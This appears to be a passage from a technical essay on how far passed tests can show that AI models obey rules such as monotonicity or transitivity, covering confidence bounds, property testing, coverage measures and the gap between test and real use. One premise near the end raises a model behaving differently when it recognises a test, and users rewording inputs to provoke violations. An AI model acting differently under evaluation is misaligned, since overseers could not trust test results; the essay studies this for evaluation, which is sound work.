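The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance. Sequential methods allow repeated checks, and some treat testing as a series of bets. To test whether the violation rate is at least 0.1%, a hypothetical bettor starts with $1 and bets that it is lower. Each pass multiplies the money by 0.9995/0.999, and each violation halves it. If the rate is 0.1% or more, the bets do not favour the bettor, so the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check after every case and, if the money reaches $20, stop and conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. With no violations, this takes about 5,990 passes, compared with 3,000 when the number of tests is fixed, but each violation adds only about 1,390 passes.

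More refined betting methods can come closer to the exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) simulated 200 cases with a true rate of 10% and reported an average upper bound of 15.6% for a betting method and 14.3% for Clopper-Pearson.

### Can passes make exact obedience probable?

None of these bounds gives the probability that a model obeys the axiom exactly. Bayes' theorem does, but only if the tester supplies a prior probability, π, that the violation rate is zero. After n passes,

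P(rate = 0) = π / (π + (1 − π)L),

where L is the probability that a model that does break the axiom would pass all n tests. If π is zero, the result is zero however large n is. Any prior that spreads its probability smoothly over all rates has this property, including the uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues use. A zero prior is also correct for rules such as "never pick the worse option", which a model that samples from a softmax cannot obey exactly.

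If π is positive, the result depends on how often violating models break the rule. Suppose π is 1% and the model passes 3,000 tests. If a violating model is equally likely to have any violation rate from 0 to 1, L is 1/3,001 and the probability of exact obedience rises to 97%. But if violating models have a rate of 0.01%, L is 0.74 and the probability rises only to 1.3%. The uniform assumption gives a higher probability because it treats rare violations as unlikely, with only one violating model in 1,000 having a rate below 0.1%.

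Passing many tests can be strong evidence that a model will pass the next one but weak evidence that it will pass every test in a long future run. Suppose the prior on the violation rate is uniform, with no special weight on a rate of exactly zero. A model that has passed 3,000 tests then has a 99.97% chance of passing the next one, but only a 0.3% chance of passing all of the next million.

A clean run can also help distinguish between two nonzero violation rates, best when both are fairly high. By Kaur's formula, 520 passes reduce the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but reduce the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate by a factor of only about 1.3.

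### What a certificate guarantees

Some researchers present such intervals as formal certificates. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for producing them. The tester writes a program that builds random prompts, sends them to the model and has a judge label the answers. Software then calculates an interval, usually Clopper-Pearson, for the probability of acceptable behaviour. One of the paper's programs tests a metamorphic relation with 1,000 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether an engineer is male or female.

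The certificate guarantees with 95% confidence that the true probability lies within the interval, but only for prompts from that program. Chaudhary and colleagues asked the image-reading model Qwen2-VL-7B whether a car could turn right on a clear road. With 200 simulated scenes per type of weather, the interval for the probability of a correct answer was 78% to 88% at noon in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

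The guarantee also requires independent runs. An LLM judge must start a new session for each run, and neither the judge nor any other tool may change during the test. The interval applies to what the judge labels as acceptable, and Chaudhary and colleagues treat the judge's accuracy as a separate problem.

The result also depends on how the model's tokens are chosen. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt with the default settings and obtained an interval of 94% to 99% for the probability that the address stays private. They then used software that bounds this probability over all the answers a model could generate. For Qwen-3 4B, the average interval fell to 52% to 76%.

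In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) certify a model's answers to one fixed prompt, so their guarantee covers the randomness of the answers but not the choice of prompt. In one example, they found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A certificate for 0.7 would not apply at 1.0.

A certificate can also sound stronger than it is. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false alarms in 20 independent components. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, below the preset limit of 20%, so the protocol labelled the result "safety confirmed". The paper adds that this is no guarantee for kinds of component the test did not include.

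### Claims of extreme reliability

Engineers had a similar debate about aircraft software long before LLMs. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, which would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. The paper makes an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time falls to 16 days. LLMs may sometimes come closer to this exception than aircraft software does, because testers can run many copies at once.

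Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no particular belief about the failure rate and a program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. It would need to run for a billion hours without a failure before it had an even chance of lasting a billion more.

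Littlewood and Strigini find that combining test results with earlier evidence through Bayes' theorem helps only modestly. Testers rarely start from ignorance, since they may know how developers built the system and how well similar systems have worked. But in one example, an observer can conclude after a 1,000-hour test that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test. The record of a development method is also limited evidence. If all ten earlier products succeeded and the observer started from ignorance, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%.

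Evidence that a system has no faults at all can justify much more confidence than passed tests alone. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, distinguish a system's "probability of perfection", which is π in the Bayesian formula, from confidence that its failure rate is below some number. Suppose a proof and a check of the code justify 90% confidence that a monotone credit network obeys the loan rule exactly. The network then has at least a 90% chance of handling a million cases without a violation, and any passes raise that chance. Testing alone, starting from a uniform prior, would take about nine million passes to reach 90%. An ordinary LLM has no such proof, so a tester has little basis for a high π.

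The feasible limit therefore varies between systems. Littlewood and Strigini deny ever proposing one number for all software, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but impractical in others. Littlewood and Strigini also note that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt is about whether the oracle judges outputs correctly.

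A high prior also needs evidence. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong. A record of how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false would help justify a prior such as 90%, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was keeping one.

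## How far a model is from obeying the axiom

After a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can bound its violation rate at 0.1%. But a model with that rate may still be as far from obeying the axiom as any model can be.

Suppose a resume screener takes 1,000 yes-or-no qualifications and answers "shortlist" or "reject". Monotonicity requires that gaining a qualification never turns a shortlisting into a rejection. This screener shortlists everyone without a driving licence and rejects everyone with one. A tester picks a random candidate, switches one random qualification and compares the two answers. Each comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching the licence, which is the only way to reveal a violation. A tester who makes 1,000 comparisons therefore has a 37% chance of finding no violation, and one who makes 3,000 still has a 5% chance.

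Yet half of the screener's answers would have to change for it to obey the axiom, so its distance from the axiom is one half. Each candidate without a licence has a counterpart who differs only in having one, and at least one answer in each pair has to change. No yes-or-no model can be further away because, as *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions* (2019) points out, a model that gives everybody the same answer is monotone, and making all the answers the same never requires changing more than half of them.

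### Accept, reject or leave undecided

Property testing is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies what a small number of queries can reveal about this distance. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, sets out the standard version. The tester chooses a distance ε, and the test has to meet two requirements, each with probability at least 2/3:

- It accepts any function that has the property.
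- It rejects any function whose distance from the property is at least ε.

If the function breaks the rule but its distance is below ε, either verdict counts as correct. Many tests reject only after finding a violation, so they never reject a function that obeys the rule.

Without the undecided cases, testing would take far too many queries. If someone changes a monotone function's answer on a single input, a tester is unlikely to notice. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) works out how many queries are needed for auctions in which each of n people bids high or low, and raising a bid must never win the bidder less. Detecting a single violation takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries, but distinguishing an auction that always obeys the rule from one at distance ε takes only about n/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

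The number of queries also depends on the axiom. Roughgarden contrasts monotonicity with linearity, the rule that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). A function far from linear breaks this rule on many random pairs, so the number of queries needed to test linearity depends only on ε, while for monotonicity it also depends on the number of features.

### Switching one feature at a time

Computer scientists call the test that switches one random feature the edge tester. According to Belovs and Blais (2015), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity*, Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron introduced it in 1998. To find how much distance a given violation rate can hide, Roughgarden's proof repairs the function and counts the changes:

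1. Take one feature and find every pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and violate the axiom. Swap the two answers in each of these pairs.
2. The swaps fix every violation for that feature. They may move violations for other features, but checking four neighbouring inputs at a time shows that they never increase the number.
3. Do the same for each remaining feature. The function is then monotone, and the repair has changed at most two answers for every violating pair in the original function.

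With n features, there are 2ⁿ inputs and n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ in one feature. If a share p of the pairs violate the axiom, the repair changes at most p × n × 2ⁿ answers, so the distance is at most np.

The distance is also at least p/2, because changing one answer can fix at most n pairs. A screener that shortlists everyone except the one candidate with all 1,000 qualifications is exactly at this minimum. The licence screener is within a factor of two of the maximum. The violation rate alone therefore leaves the distance uncertain by a factor of up to 2n.

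Combining the upper limit with the rule of three, a tester who sees m passes and no violations can bound the distance at 3n/m.

| Yes-or-no features | Bound on distance after 3,000 passes | Passes needed for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | None | 30,000 |

### Switching several features at once

A tester can detect the licence screener's violations much faster by adding more qualifications at once. If the tester gives a random candidate about half of the qualifications they lack, about a quarter of the comparisons show a violation, because half of the candidates start without a licence and about half of those gain one.

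Large steps do not always reveal violations. Suppose another screener rejects everyone with fewer than 485 of the 1,000 qualifications, shortlists everyone with more than 515, and uses the licence rule in between. About two-thirds of random candidates fall in the middle range, so the distance from monotonicity is about one third. Adding 250 qualifications moves any candidate in that range above 515, where the screener shortlists everyone, so the comparison shows no violation.

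| Qualifications added | Comparisons that show a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.47% |
| 250 | 0% |

Medium-sized steps work best here, and researchers first used them to improve on the edge tester in 2013. By 2015, Khot, Minzer and Safra had reduced the number of queries to about √n/ε², again apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed ε, a model with 100 times as many features then needs about ten times as many queries, instead of 100 times as many.

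A tester might do better still by using each answer to choose the next query. Belovs and Blais describe a search that starts with one rejected and one shortlisted candidate. It mixes their qualifications at random, substitutes the mixture for whichever candidate received the same answer, and repeats until the two candidates differ in only one qualification. On the original licence screener, the search always ends at the licence, after about 13 answers on average. They proved that a version of this search needs about log n queries when the model adds up weighted features and no single weight is large.

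But choosing queries this way hardly helps for yes-or-no functions in general. In *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (November 2025) proved that no test can reduce the exponent of n below 1/2 by any fixed amount. Their proof builds on earlier constructions that divide the inputs into a huge number of regions and reverse a different secret feature in each. To find a violation, the tester has to switch a region's secret feature without leaving that region, and switching many features at once usually leaves it.

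Larger steps do not help with the auction rule, because it restricts what a bidder wins only when that bidder's bid changes and all other bids stay the same. If several bidders change their bids together, almost any change in the result is consistent with the rule. Milionis and Pires therefore find that testing auctions takes about n/ε queries, with no square-root shortcut.

### Past decisions and approximate obedience

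All these tests let the tester choose the inputs. An auditor who has only a log of past decisions is much worse off, because the axiom directly restricts only pairs in which one candidate has every qualification the other has. With 20 yes-or-no features, the chance that two random candidates form such a pair is 0.6%. With 100 features, it is less than one in a trillion. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions* (2023) shows that a test that uses only random examples and never rejects a monotone function needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

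The standard definition is also awkward for a model that nobody expects to obey the axiom perfectly. It allows a test to reject a model that is only 0.01% away from obeying the axiom, even if ε is 10%. A tolerant test must accept any function closer than one limit and reject any function further away than a higher limit, which amounts to estimating the distance.

This is much harder. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the limits are fixed percentages close enough together, a tester who chooses all queries in advance needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 2^(c·n^(1/4)), for some constant c > 0. The 2019 paper on approximating the distance gives an efficient method if the limits differ by a factor of about √n. With 10,000 features, that factor is about 100, ignoring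 logarithmic factors, so the method could distinguish a distance of 0.1% from one of 10%, but not 5% from 10%.

### Cycles in pairwise choices

Suppose a model compares every pair of n items and always chooses the same item from a given pair, with no ties. Its distance from transitivity is the smallest share of pairs on which it would have to reverse its choice for all its choices to fit a ranking. The tester draws random triples of items and counts how many form cycles.

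Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, proved that if a model would have to reverse at least εn² pairs, its choices contain at least cε²n³ cycles, where c is a positive constant. Because ε is squared, halving the distance can reduce the number of cycles to a quarter. They also give a construction that shows no better power of ε is possible. With 330 items, it can look like this:

- The items form 11 blocks of 30, and every item in an earlier block beats every item in a later one.
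- Each block contains three groups of ten, A, B and C. Every item in A beats every item in B, every item in B beats every item in C, and every item in C beats every item in A.
- Choices within a group follow a ranking.

Each cycle contains one item from each of the three groups in a block, so there are 11 × 10³ = 11,000 cycles among 5,935,160 triples, a violation rate of about 0.185%. Removing them all would require reversing at least 100 pairs in each block, or 1,100 of the 54,285 pairs in total. That distance, about 2% of pairs, is about 11 times the violation rate. A tester who draws 500 random triples has about a 40% chance of finding no cycles.

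The theorem lets a tester bound the distance after a run without cycles, but the constant from the proof, which Fox and Sudakov did not try to optimize, is too weak for most purposes. If a share t of triples are cycles, the theorem implies that the model has to reverse at most about 22√t of the pairs. After 3,000 triples without a cycle, t could still be 0.1%, which gives a bound of 70%. This is no help because reversing half of the pairs is always enough. With 300,000 triples the bound falls to about 7%, but asking about all 54,285 pairs would take fewer queries. For a few hundred items or fewer, the tester can collect every comparison, as Wasson and colleagues did with their seven moral principles.

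The cycles may also be concentrated among a few items. *Large unavoidable subtournaments* (Long, 2015) showed that when the distance is small, a set of choices either contains many more cycles than Fox and Sudakov's minimum or has a large subset of items that is at least twice as far from a ranking as the full set. In the example, 25% of the triples within a single block are cycles. A tester who knows roughly which items the model ranks close together can therefore find cycles much faster by drawing triples from those items.

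### When near-obedience means dictatorship

We can sometimes learn more from a low violation rate when several axioms apply together. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options. He required that the result always be a ranking, that the rule follow unanimous preferences, and that the group's choice between two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Only a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking, satisfies all three.

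Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, calculates that when many voters rank three options at random, majority voting produces a cycle 8.8% of the time. Another rule might seem to be a practical way out if it produced cycles extremely rarely. Arrow's theorem guarantees only that some combination of votes causes a cycle, and with three options and ten voters that could be one combination in 60 million.

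Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, proved that if a rule decides each pair of options separately and random votes almost never lead to a cycle, the rule is close to one that never produces a cycle. This holds for any number of voters. With three options, the rules that never produce a cycle either follow one voter, possibly in reverse, or always put the same option at the top or bottom. Drawing random votes and checking for cycles therefore tests whether a rule is close to one of these.

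These guarantees apply only when cycles are very rare. Mossel's guarantee that a rule is within a distance of about ε requires a cycle rate below exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is a constant. If ε is 10%, the exponent is −C times 10²¹. Keller (2010) raised the limit to a constant times ε³ in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, and showed that this is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Keller describes the constant from the proof as extremely low, so a tester still can't convert a measured cycle rate of 0.1% into a useful bound on the distance.

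A chatbot that writes out a complete ranking cannot produce a cycle. Mossel's 2020 book gives an argument by Noam Nisan for this case. The tester draws random votes, then redraws them while keeping each voter's preference between two options, a and b. If, for every such pair, the system almost never changes its own order of a and b, it must again be close to a dictatorship or one of the other rules that always satisfy both axioms.

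"AND testing" gives a similar result for yes-or-no judgments. Suppose a court should convict only if the defendant did the act and intended it. One judge accepts both claims, a second accepts only the act, and a third accepts only the intent. A majority accepts each claim, but only one of the three judges would convict. If three judges decide on each claim at random, this conflict occurs 9.4% of the time. The rate approaches 25% as the number of judges grows.

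*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that a voting rule that almost always avoids the conflict is close to a constant answer or an oligarchy. An oligarchy returns yes only if every member of a fixed group votes yes, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. An earlier result by Nehama bounded the distance by roughly (nε)^(1/3), where ε is the rate of conflicts and n the number of voters. With 1,000 voters and a conflict rate of 0.1%, that bound is about 1, the largest possible distance, so it doesn't rule out any voting rule. The newer theorem does not depend on the number of voters, but it does not state how close the rule must be for a given conflict rate.

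These theorems imply that a chatbot that combines stakeholders' views one question at a time, and almost never contradicts itself, may be following one stakeholder or ignoring them all. A tester can check by changing one stakeholder's views at a time and seeing how often the answer changes.

A system can pass separate tests of two axioms without being close to any system that satisfies both. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) considers groups that sort objects into categories and must leave no category empty. One rule follows the group whenever everyone agrees about an object and otherwise assigns the object to a category preset for it. This rule always respects unanimity. If ten people sort objects into three categories at random, they agree on a given object only once in 19,683 cases, so the rule also almost never leaves a category empty. When there are at least three categories,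 only dictatorships satisfy both axioms in every case, but this rule ignores nearly everything people say and is not close to any dictatorship.

### What carries over to language models

The theorems treat a model as a function with one fixed answer for every input. A tester can turn an LLM into such a function by taking the more likely of its two answers, but needs repeated calls to find out which one that is. Suppose a template has 20 qualifications and the tester wants to detect a distance of 10%, which takes about 600 comparisons. With two resumes per comparison and 20 calls per resume, as in the earlier test of the loan rule, the tester needs about 24,000 calls. At that test's false-alarm rate of up to 2%, about 12 comparisons could falsely show a violation, so the tester has to recheck each apparent violation.

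The domain also has to be finite and have a known structure. The template with 20 qualifications produces 1,048,576 resumes, and a bound on the distance applies only to those. Free text has no fixed list of features, so the n in the formulas is undefined. Counting every possible fact in a resume as a feature would make n too large for the bound to be useful.

Most of the theorems assume that every input is equally likely. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (2014) covers features whose values are not equally likely, and *Downsampling for Testing and Learning in Product Distributions* (2020) gives a monotonicity test for cases where the tester does not know the probabilities. Both still assume that the features are independent, but features can be correlated. For example, someone with a medical licence almost certainly has a medical degree. Mossel's theorem also extends to voters who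 favour some rankings over others, but they must still vote independently.

Weighting all inputs equally can make a serious fault look tiny. Suppose a screener rejects everyone with at least 18 of the 20 qualifications and shortlists everyone else. Only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible resumes have that many, so the distance from monotonicity is 0.02%, even though the screener rejects all the best candidates. If the tester instead weights each resume by how often the employer receives it, and 5% of real applicants have at least 18 qualifications, the distance could be as high as 5%.

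## Coverage and the choice of test inputs

A template with 20 optional qualifications produces about a million resumes, few enough for a computer to list. Free text allows far more inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible 100-token prompts, and a trillion tests would reach only one in 10⁴⁸⁸ of them. A tester therefore has to divide the inputs, or the model's internal states, into categories. Coverage is the share of those categories that the tests have reached, so it depends on how the tester defines them.

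Testers measure coverage because a random sample consists mostly of common cases. Greer (2022) argues in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* that judging a model by its likely error on a reference dataset discourages developers from looking for failures in unusual cases. But a test can reach a category of inputs without revealing the violations in it, so a coverage measure is useful for finding violations only if tests with higher coverage tend to find more of them.

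### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

NC = (number of neurons with output above t for some test input) / (total number of neurons).

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. One input activates four of them at a threshold of 0, for 67% coverage, but only one at a threshold of 0.75, for 17% coverage.

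*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed replacing code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. A neural network performs much the same calculations on every input, so a handful of inputs can run nearly all of its code. Activating all of its neurons is harder. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

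Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find faults. They took two algorithms that make small changes to images until a network makes a mistake, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. With eight networks, they generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of faults found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they do not call the measure useless. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), the faults found in earlier, more favourable results probably came from the search for errors that accompanied the high coverage.

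Language models give similar results. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared enlarging a set of test texts with harmful edits, which made the model err, and with harmless random edits, which left its answer unchanged. Across several coverage measures, the harmful edits raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. In models of the same general design as today's chatbots, for example, harmless edits raised one measure by 21.6 points and harmful edits by 22.1. Almost all of the gain came from the texts being new. Using coverage to guide test generation revealed less than 5% more errors.

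Neuron coverage is better at detecting a lack of variety. Ren and colleagues compared sets of varied texts with sets made by lightly editing a few of them. In 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure, coverage ranked the sets correctly by variety. But one of the newer measures can fall when a tester adds ordinary inputs, and a modified version of it gives different results if the tester supplies the same inputs in a different order.

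A further problem for testing axioms is that neuron coverage counts each input separately, while most axioms relate two or more answers. Two resumes might activate only neurons that earlier tests had activated, yet the model could still give the better one a lower score. The tester also needs access to the model's internal activations, which developers of proprietary models rarely provide.

### Combinatorial coverage

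Combinatorial coverage applies when a tester can describe the inputs by a list of factors, each with a few possible values. Full t-way coverage means that the tests include every combination of values for every choice of t factors. Suppose a tester compares pairs of resumes and varies the language, the order and the format. With two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

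| Test | Language | Stronger resume | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | First | List |
| 2 | English | Second | Prose |
| 3 | Japanese | First | Prose |
| 4 | Japanese | Second | List |

Test 3 detects a model that always picks the weaker resume when the text is Japanese prose, but all four tests miss a model that does so only when the stronger resume also comes second. The number of tests saved by covering pairs of values instead of all combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair.

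*TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method assumes most failures depend on only a few factors. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) checked how well this works for small models that answer questions about images. They used five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of an image change with a question change. None of the changes should alter the answer, so each test checks a metamorphic relation.

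The model Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and after each change alone. At least one combination of changes made it fail on 155 of these questions, or 28.7%, although it failed only 0.51% of the combined tests. On one question, it still answered "black" after either a slight blur or an edit that swapped similar-looking characters, but answered "brown" after both. Chance explains little of this, because when the researchers reran the tests for the two Qwen models, about 90% of the failures recurred, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures.

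Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question. Because they had already run all 400 combinations, they could compare different choices of 25:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Every pair of factor values | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models | 80% | 80% |

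Covering every pair of factor values worked better than choosing tests at random but worse than trying the strongest changes first. The four factors were the image change, its strength, the question change and its strength, and many failures required particular values of all four. Testing only the strongest changes would also miss some failures, since Qwen2.5-VL failed some weaker combination on 14% of the questions where it had passed all 25 tests that combine two changes at full strength.

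A covering array covers only the factors that the tester included. It also reliably exposes a violation only if the violation appears every time the combination that triggers it is tested. If an LLM picks the weaker resume in only half of its runs on Japanese prose, a single run of test 3 misses the violation half the time.

### Semantic coverage

Free text has no ready-made list of factors, so testers of language models also group prompts by meaning. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then uses these lists to sort the prompts into clusters. Semantic coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one test.

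*Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) applies this to systems that look up documents before answering. It finds clusters with low coverage and has an LLM suggest questions to fill the gaps. The gaps it finds depend on the embedding model, since some models group related texts more tightly than others.

A count of clusters can overstate how much real use the tests represent. If tests reach 45 of 50 clusters, coverage is 90%, but if the other five contain 40% of what users ask, the tests represent only 60% of real use. Tests can also be concentrated in a few clusters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) examined several sets of test prompts with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and higher for clustered ones. Every set scored above 0.6. Like the variants of one scenario described earlier,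 tests in the same cluster count as fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose that coverage should not rise when paraphrases of existing tests or irrelevant prompts are added, and both requirements would also suit tests of axioms. They argue that neuron coverage fails both because almost any change of wording activates different neurons. They instead use a small set of relevant prompts to find directions in the model's internal states that correspond to the concepts under test, and measure coverage only along those directions.

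Grouping inputs by meaning can hide the differences an axiom is about. Two loan applications that are identical except for incomes of $19,999 and $20,000 will almost certainly share a cluster, yet the model in the earlier example approved one and refused the other. Semantic coverage is therefore better for choosing a test's source inputs, such as the kinds of job and applicant, than for choosing the edits to them.

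### Estimating what the tests have not seen

All these measures require the tester to define the categories in advance. A method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during the Second World War needs only a way of telling whether two runs show the same kind of behaviour. Suppose a tester sorts 10,000 runs by what the model did, and 40 kinds of behaviour appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next run will show a new kind is

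f₁/n = 40/10,000 = 0.4%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of runs. To see why, pick any of the 10,000 runs and imagine that it came last. It would have shown something new only if no other run showed the same kind of behaviour, and that is true of exactly 40 runs. At this rate, the tester can expect to wait about 250 runs for the next new kind.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the estimate into software testing by comparing testing to the search for new species in a rainforest. Böhme tested an image-reading program with randomly altered files and treated each path through its code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The program had never crashed, so any input that would crash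 it belonged to an unseen species. The estimated chance of a new species was therefore also an estimated ceiling on the crash rate.

A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. If 20 kinds appeared exactly twice, the number of unseen kinds is at least about 40²/(2 × 20) = 40. Together they would account for about 0.4% of runs.

A tester with a reliable oracle can put a tighter bound on the rate of one particular violation. If all 10,000 runs obey the axiom, the rule of three bounds its violation rate at 0.03%, well below 0.4%. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for behaviour that the tester has not yet written a rule for.

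The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent runs from one fixed distribution.** A guided search breaks this assumption. Böhme's program used one, although the estimates were still fairly accurate.
- **The same inputs in future.** The estimate covers only inputs that the generator can produce, in the same proportions.
- **One kind per input.** Böhme requires an input to show the same kind of behaviour every time. An LLM's answers vary, but a tester can treat the random draws as part of the input.
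- **Sensible categories.** If the tester puts every run into one broad category, such as "ranks two resumes", the estimate is zero even if the model gets one pair in 20,000 wrong.

Categories can also be too narrow. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates f₁ and therefore the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the idea to situations that appear fewer than five times. The paper used recordings from wearable sensors, divided first by activity alone and then also by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The share of thinly covered situations grew as the divisions became finer, reaching about 95%.

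Even with good categories, 0.4% is an estimate rather than a limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that with probability at least 1 − γ the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 5.1 percentage points. It is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 points would take about 26 million runs.

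### From few violations in tests to few in use

A developer who reports a low violation rate usually wants readers to conclude that violations will be rare in practice. That conclusion needs four premises besides the test result:

1. Test inputs resemble the inputs that people will send.
2. Users do not seek out inputs that cause violations.
3. The model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.
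4. The version in use is the version that the tester examined.

The statistical bounds in the earlier sections support none of these, because they describe only the tested system on inputs from the test distribution.

### Do test inputs resemble real ones?

The violation rate in use depends on how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose that within each kind, the model breaks the axiom equally often in tests and in use. If no kind is more than R times as common in use as in the tests, then

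violation rate in use ≤ R × violation rate in tests.

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, its violation rate on prompts like those in the tests is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The rate in use could be up to R times higher, where R is the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests. If R is 20, the rate in use could be as high as 2%. If users send a kind of prompt that the tests never include, R is infinite and the tests put no limit on the rate in use.

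Real prompts differ considerably between times, places and groups of users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million requests to OpenAI models. They trained small models on prompts and answers from one period, region or group of users, then had them answer prompts from another. An LLM judge compared their answers with those of models trained on data that matched the new prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons on average, and 88% when the prompts came from a different group of users. The study did not measure violations of axioms, but it suggests that a result from one group of users may not hold for another.

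Test questions can also differ from the questions users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate change tests mainly covered science and fact lookup, whereas users wanted broader knowledge they could apply.

The best way to choose test inputs is to sample them from real traffic. For a model that scores resumes, a tester can draw a random sample of the resumes an employer receives, make a small edit to each one, and compare the model's scores before and after. The sample has the right mix of jobs, languages and spelling mistakes without anyone having to list them. However, it comes from past users, so the tester has to repeat the sampling as users change, and a new product has no traffic to sample.

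Rare but serious cases may hardly appear in such a sample. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) therefore combines real prompts, left mostly unedited, with prompts written by experts and synthetic ones that fill gaps in coverage. As with guided search, the tester should exclude the added cases when estimating the violation rate in ordinary use. If the model breaks the axiom on 2 of 1,000 real prompts and 60 of 1,000 expert ones, the pooled rate is 3.1%, but the estimate for ordinary use is 0.2%.

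### Do users look for failures?

A random sample of past prompts comes mostly from people who had no reason to look for violations. An applicant whom a bank has refused has a reason, and can reword the application until the model approves it. Others can then copy the wording that worked. A violation that was rare in tests may therefore become common in use, even if the model doesn't change.

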